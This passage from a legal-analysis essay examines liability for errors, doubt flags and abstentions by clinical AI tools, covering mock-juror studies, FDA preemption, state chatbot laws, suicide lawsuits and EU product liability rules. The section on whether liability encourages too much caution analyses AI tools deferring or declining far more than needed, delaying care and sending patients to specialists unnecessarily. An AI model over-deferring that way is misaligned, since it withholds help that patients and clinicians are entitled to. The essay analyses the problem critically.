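The maker would reply that a radiologist also read the scan and missed the clot. The patient would then need evidence that the radiologist would have done better without the program's wrong answer. The mammography experiment on automation bias would help her, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that opaque models make it harder to prove what caused an error.

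Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product or a service, to which only negligence law applies. A 2020 article on Britain and Ireland, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable because a clinician makes the final decision. That reasoning is weaker for a program that reports normal X-rays by itself.

### The tool shows doubt and the doctor goes ahead

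Suppose the ward software recommends a dose of blood thinner but flags that the creatinine result is missing. The doctor prescribes the dose, and the patient bleeds because her kidneys are failing. Her claim against the doctor is stronger than in the first case because the record shows that the software flagged the missing result. The doctor may still have acted reasonably. If the patient was getting worse quickly, waiting an hour for a blood test could have been the greater risk. A one-line note made at the time explaining this would be valuable evidence.

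The maker has a good defense here in the learned intermediary doctrine, which most US states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices. Under this doctrine, a maker can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. Courts have not worked out what counts as an adequate warning from a program that expresses doubt. "Creatinine missing: dose may be unsafe" probably qualifies. An unexplained score of 55% or a sentence on page 40 of the manual might not. In some states, a maker can still be liable for a defective design even if its warning was adequate.

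The doctrine fits consumer chatbots poorly because no doctor stands between the chatbot and the patient. If a patient acts on a chatbot's advice even though it was marked as uncertain, the company would probably rely on its disclaimer and argue that the patient was partly at fault.

### The tool abstains and nobody picks up the case

If a tool's "image quality insufficient" message sits unread over a weekend, the hospital is the most likely defendant. The patient could argue that the hospital had no reliable system for reading rejected scans. If someone saw the message and did nothing, she could also sue that person. Hospitals and doctors already have a duty to follow up on tests they order, and a court would probably treat a rejected scan much like an unread one. No reported decision appears to have addressed this for a clinical AI tool.

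The maker may share the blame if the tool's message was misleading or easy to miss. For example, a program might show rejected scans in the same gray type as normal ones or drop them from the worklist. A maker that told hospitals in writing to have a radiologist read every rejected scan within an hour would have a much stronger defense.

Causation is often the hardest part of a case about delay. Suppose a patient who died would have had a 45% chance of survival with prompt treatment, and the delay reduced it to 20%. Some states require the family to show that the patient would more likely than not have survived with prompt care, so their claim fails there because 45% is less than half. Other states allow compensation for the 25-point drop in the chance of survival.

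### The tool abstains so often that care is delayed

This is the least settled of the four cases. A patient could bring a design claim, arguing that the maker set the abstention threshold too strictly, or a negligence claim, arguing that the hospital bought a program without enough staff to handle the cases it rejected. An individual doctor is an unlikely defendant unless she ignored a growing backlog.

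In the example of 1,000 scans, the program set aside 200, including scans from 40 patients with clots. If it had answered, it would have found the clot in 28 of those 40. So a patient in that group could argue that the program would probably have caught her clot, and a stored score could confirm it. But answering all 200 scans would also have produced 65 errors. The maker could cite those errors to justify the threshold, especially if it had compared the consequences of answering and declining before launch.

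Most patients sent to a specialist unnecessarily because a tool declined too often would never sue. A wasted trip to an eye clinic costs a day's pay, far less than a lawsuit. A hospital has a more practical claim for breach of contract if the tool answers only 75% of cases and the contract promised 95%.

### Experiments with mock jurors

Researchers have used hypothetical trials to estimate how jurors would treat doctors who use AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. The radiologist's defense was weaker if the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, half of the participants sided with the patient. That fell to a third when the researchers told participants the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans cleared by the AI that are abnormal.

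A 2026 experiment by members of the same team used the same case to test whether it matters if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's flag. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read one of two versions. In both, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly called it normal. Nearly 75% decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when he or she read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. With about 140 people in each group, the true gap could be about 11 to 33 percentage points.

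The German mammography study PRAIM used the same order for suspicious scans, so this workflow may help both patients and radiologists, though it takes extra time. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether a second reading protects the radiologist from liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

Abstention could change how disclosing a program's error rates affects a radiologist's liability. In the example of 1,000 scans, the program's false omission rate is 1.8% when it answers every scan and 0.4% when it sets aside 200. A radiologist who wrongly accepted an all-clear from the version that abstains could tell a jury that its all-clears were almost always right. But its alarms are more reliable too (39% are false, compared with 51%), so a radiologist who wrongly dismissed one would have a weaker excuse. The experiments haven't tested this comparison.

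Experiments on treatment decisions have produced similar results. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. Their case involved a woman with ovarian cancer, and participants rated whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have chosen the same chemotherapy dose. The table regroups their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, by the dose the patient received.

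| Group and dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| 1,202 US adults, nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians, standard dose | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| 248 German physicians, nonstandard dose | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults, standard dose | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| 1,358 German adults, nonstandard dose | 4.80 | 4.73 |

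(The paper lists one of the German physicians' ratings as 60.07, presumably a typo for 6.07.) US adults rated the doctor's decision 0.42 points higher when the AI supported it, whichever dose the doctor chose, and 0.29 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. But every average was above the midpoint of 4, so people tended to find even the lowest-rated decision reasonable. The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while US jurors choose between experts hired by each side. The physicians were the most lenient of the three groups, but they came from four academic hospitals and may not resemble the experts courts appoint.

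None of these experiments included a tool that abstained. Researchers could easily add one by keeping the missed brain bleed and changing the AI's output to "not assessed". Jurors might then forgive a radiologist who had no help, or they might expect more care from one who knew the scan was difficult.

### When FDA approval blocks a claim

Federal law can protect a device maker from some state claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let patients sue over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review focuses on equivalence to an existing device rather than on safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review, blocks state claims that would impose requirements different from FDA's own. Patients can still sue when a maker violates FDA's requirements if state law recognizes the same duty.

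Over 96% of AI devices come through the 510(k) route, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*. Most makers therefore can't count on the stronger protection, and a patient could challenge an abstention threshold that FDA had already reviewed. FDA's clearance would still be useful evidence that the design was reasonable. The law is less settled for devices such as IDx-DR, which FDA authorized through its De Novo route for new types of low- to moderate-risk device. Makers of software that is exempt from device law have no FDA decision to cite in their defense.

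### State laws and chatbot lawsuits

Several states have passed laws that affect these cases, and a few of them effectively require a deferral:

- **California, patient messages.** Since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their care must say so and explain how to reach a human. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed professional reviews the message first.
- **California, companion chatbots.** Since January 2026, operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue.
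- **California, defenses.** Also since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and point to other people's fault.
- **Illinois, therapy.** A 2025 law bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own.
- **Texas, diagnosis.** Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell patients and review the records it creates.

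The Illinois law in effect requires a policy refusal. None of these laws sets an acceptable rate of abstention.

The most important lawsuits so far concern general chatbots and young people who died by suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, a teenager's family alleges that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. OpenAI denies responsibility and says in court papers that ChatGPT directed the teenager more than 100 times to seek help.

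That defense requires a court to decide whether referring someone for help is enough if the chatbot then continues the conversation, a question that will also matter for medical chatbots. FDA's view of "talk to your doctor" disclaimers suggests that it isn't enough, but that view doesn't bind courts.

### The dispute between providers and developers

In 2026 hospitals and doctors pressed the government to put more responsibility on developers. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026) told federal health officials in February that providers are responsible for the care they give, but that developers of commercial AI must also be accountable when their tools cause harm. Vaidya reports that provider groups repeated the demand in their October comments on FDA's discussion paper, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools.

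Hospitals have a good argument that they lack information, since they can't inspect a vendor's training data or see how a tool's confidence scores behave elsewhere. In an earlier round of comments, covered by MedTech Dive, the American Hospital Association noted that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to monitor AI, and the American College of Surgeons wanted vendors, not surgeons, to do the monitoring.

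Developers have replied mostly about regulation. The device industry group AdvaMed told FDA that existing quality rules provide for monitoring and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may need no monitoring after launch. That argument is weak for abstention, because a locked model will reject more scans when a scanner develops a fault. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. That is sensible for measuring risk, but a maker facing a lawsuit could use that review to shift blame to the reviewer.

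FDA can require a maker to test and monitor a product, but it doesn't decide who compensates an injured patient. In its paper, FDA asks what responsibility health systems and vendors should have after deployment. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the paper's comparison of tools with an average clinician would fit with legal liability. Some lawyers question whether FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

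Providers who want FDA to require premarket approval for these tools could face more lawsuits as a result. Under *Riegel*, that approval would block many claims against the tools' makers, giving injured patients more reason to sue the doctor.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the directive's preamble, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer gives the maker less protection than the learned intermediary doctrine does in the United States.

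Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and they presume the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply. They also presume a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered. For most medical AI, a breach of the AI Act's duties on accuracy and human oversight won't support that presumption until August 2028, but a breach of existing device law can. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

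Of the four cases, the directive fits a confident error best. If a program abstains and a hospital loses track of the case, national malpractice law governs the hospital's failure. If the program was also defective, the hospital's fault doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. The directive fits over-deferral worst, because it provides compensation for death, injury and damage to property or data, but not for a wasted journey. Chatbot makers may argue that the directive doesn't cover wrong answers, because its preamble says that information is not a product.

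Directives take effect through national laws, and December 9 is also the deadline for passing them. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025, but companies that sell across the EU have to check each country separately. If a country is late, a patient there generally can't use the directive to sue a private company, and the older national law still applies. Products already on the market also stay under the old rules.

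A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped patients who sue for negligence. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one. Many abstentions would have counted as failures to produce an output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient whose rejected scan went unread therefore has to prove fault and causation under national law. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* sets out the same elements for claims against radiologists, who are liable only if their fault caused the patient's harm.

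### Whether liability encourages too much caution

Some people expect liability to lead makers to build tools that defer too often, and doctors to agree with the tools. The evidence about doctors is mixed, although the mock trials give radiologists a reason to agree. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's account that the consequences of disagreeing are too severe, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

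Doctors are aware of the liability risk. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pooled four surveys and found that 38% of respondents were concerned about accountability for misdiagnosis, but this average means little because the individual surveys ranged from 12% to 85%.

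Awareness of liability doesn't always change behavior. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in the NHS, some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software. They soon became comfortable overriding it and came to think liability would be no more of a problem than before. The endoscopists in the polyp experiment also rejected the tool's advice in most disagreements, though they had no risk of being sued. Nobody has measured how often doctors in practice change a correct reading because they fear a lawsuit.

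The earlier cost rule, which led the tool to defer patients with a risk between 1% and 80%, can illustrate the theory about makers. If the maker pays the full cost of errors but only a fifth of the cost of each deferral, because hospitals and patients pay the rest, its cheapest policy is to defer everyone with a risk between 0.2% and 96%. Lawsuits create this kind of imbalance because a missed cancer can lead to a large claim, while a needless referral almost never does.

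But makers also have to sell their products, and few hospitals would buy a program that answered only the easiest cases. Chatbots also nearly stopped giving explicit medical disclaimers between 2022 and 2025, though a company worried mainly about lawsuits would probably have kept them. They still sent most people to a doctor, including many who didn't need one. Fear of liability could explain that, but so could training on cautious medical writing. The imbalance in the law is real, but its effect on abstention rates is still uncertain.

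### What contracts and records can settle

A hospital and a vendor can agree on many of these points before anyone is hurt. The contract could set a minimum coverage, with a refund or a right to cancel if the tool falls below it. It could require notice before any change to the abstention threshold, name who must act on each type of abstention and how quickly, and specify who pays if a patient sues over a defect in the software. Vendors often try to cap their liability or make the customer responsible for every clinical decision, so a hospital should check those clauses against the four cases.

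A device maker needs similar promises from the company that supplies its language model. Even if the supplier filed information about its model with FDA, the device's sponsor would still have to show that the device is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials. If a model update makes a chatbot answer questions it used to decline, patients will probably sue the company whose name is on the product.

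These agreements allocate the cost between the companies, but they don't bind the patient, who can still sue the hospital, the maker or both.

Good records matter as much as the contract. For each case, the hospital should be able to retrieve the software version, the tool's message and any score, when staff saw it, who took over and what they decided. The doctor who went ahead without a creatinine result should record her reason in the chart. The maker should keep records of the tests it used to set the abstention threshold, including the designs it rejected, and publish error rates that a radiologist could show a jury.

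Saved AI findings can also hurt a careful radiologist in court. Some hospitals keep them permanently with the images, and Berlin observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors struggle to excuse a radiologist for missing it. Deleting the findings would be worse, since a court may assume that they were damaging. Recording the radiologist's first reading before the AI result appears is a better protection, because it lets jurors see what she thought without the AI's help.
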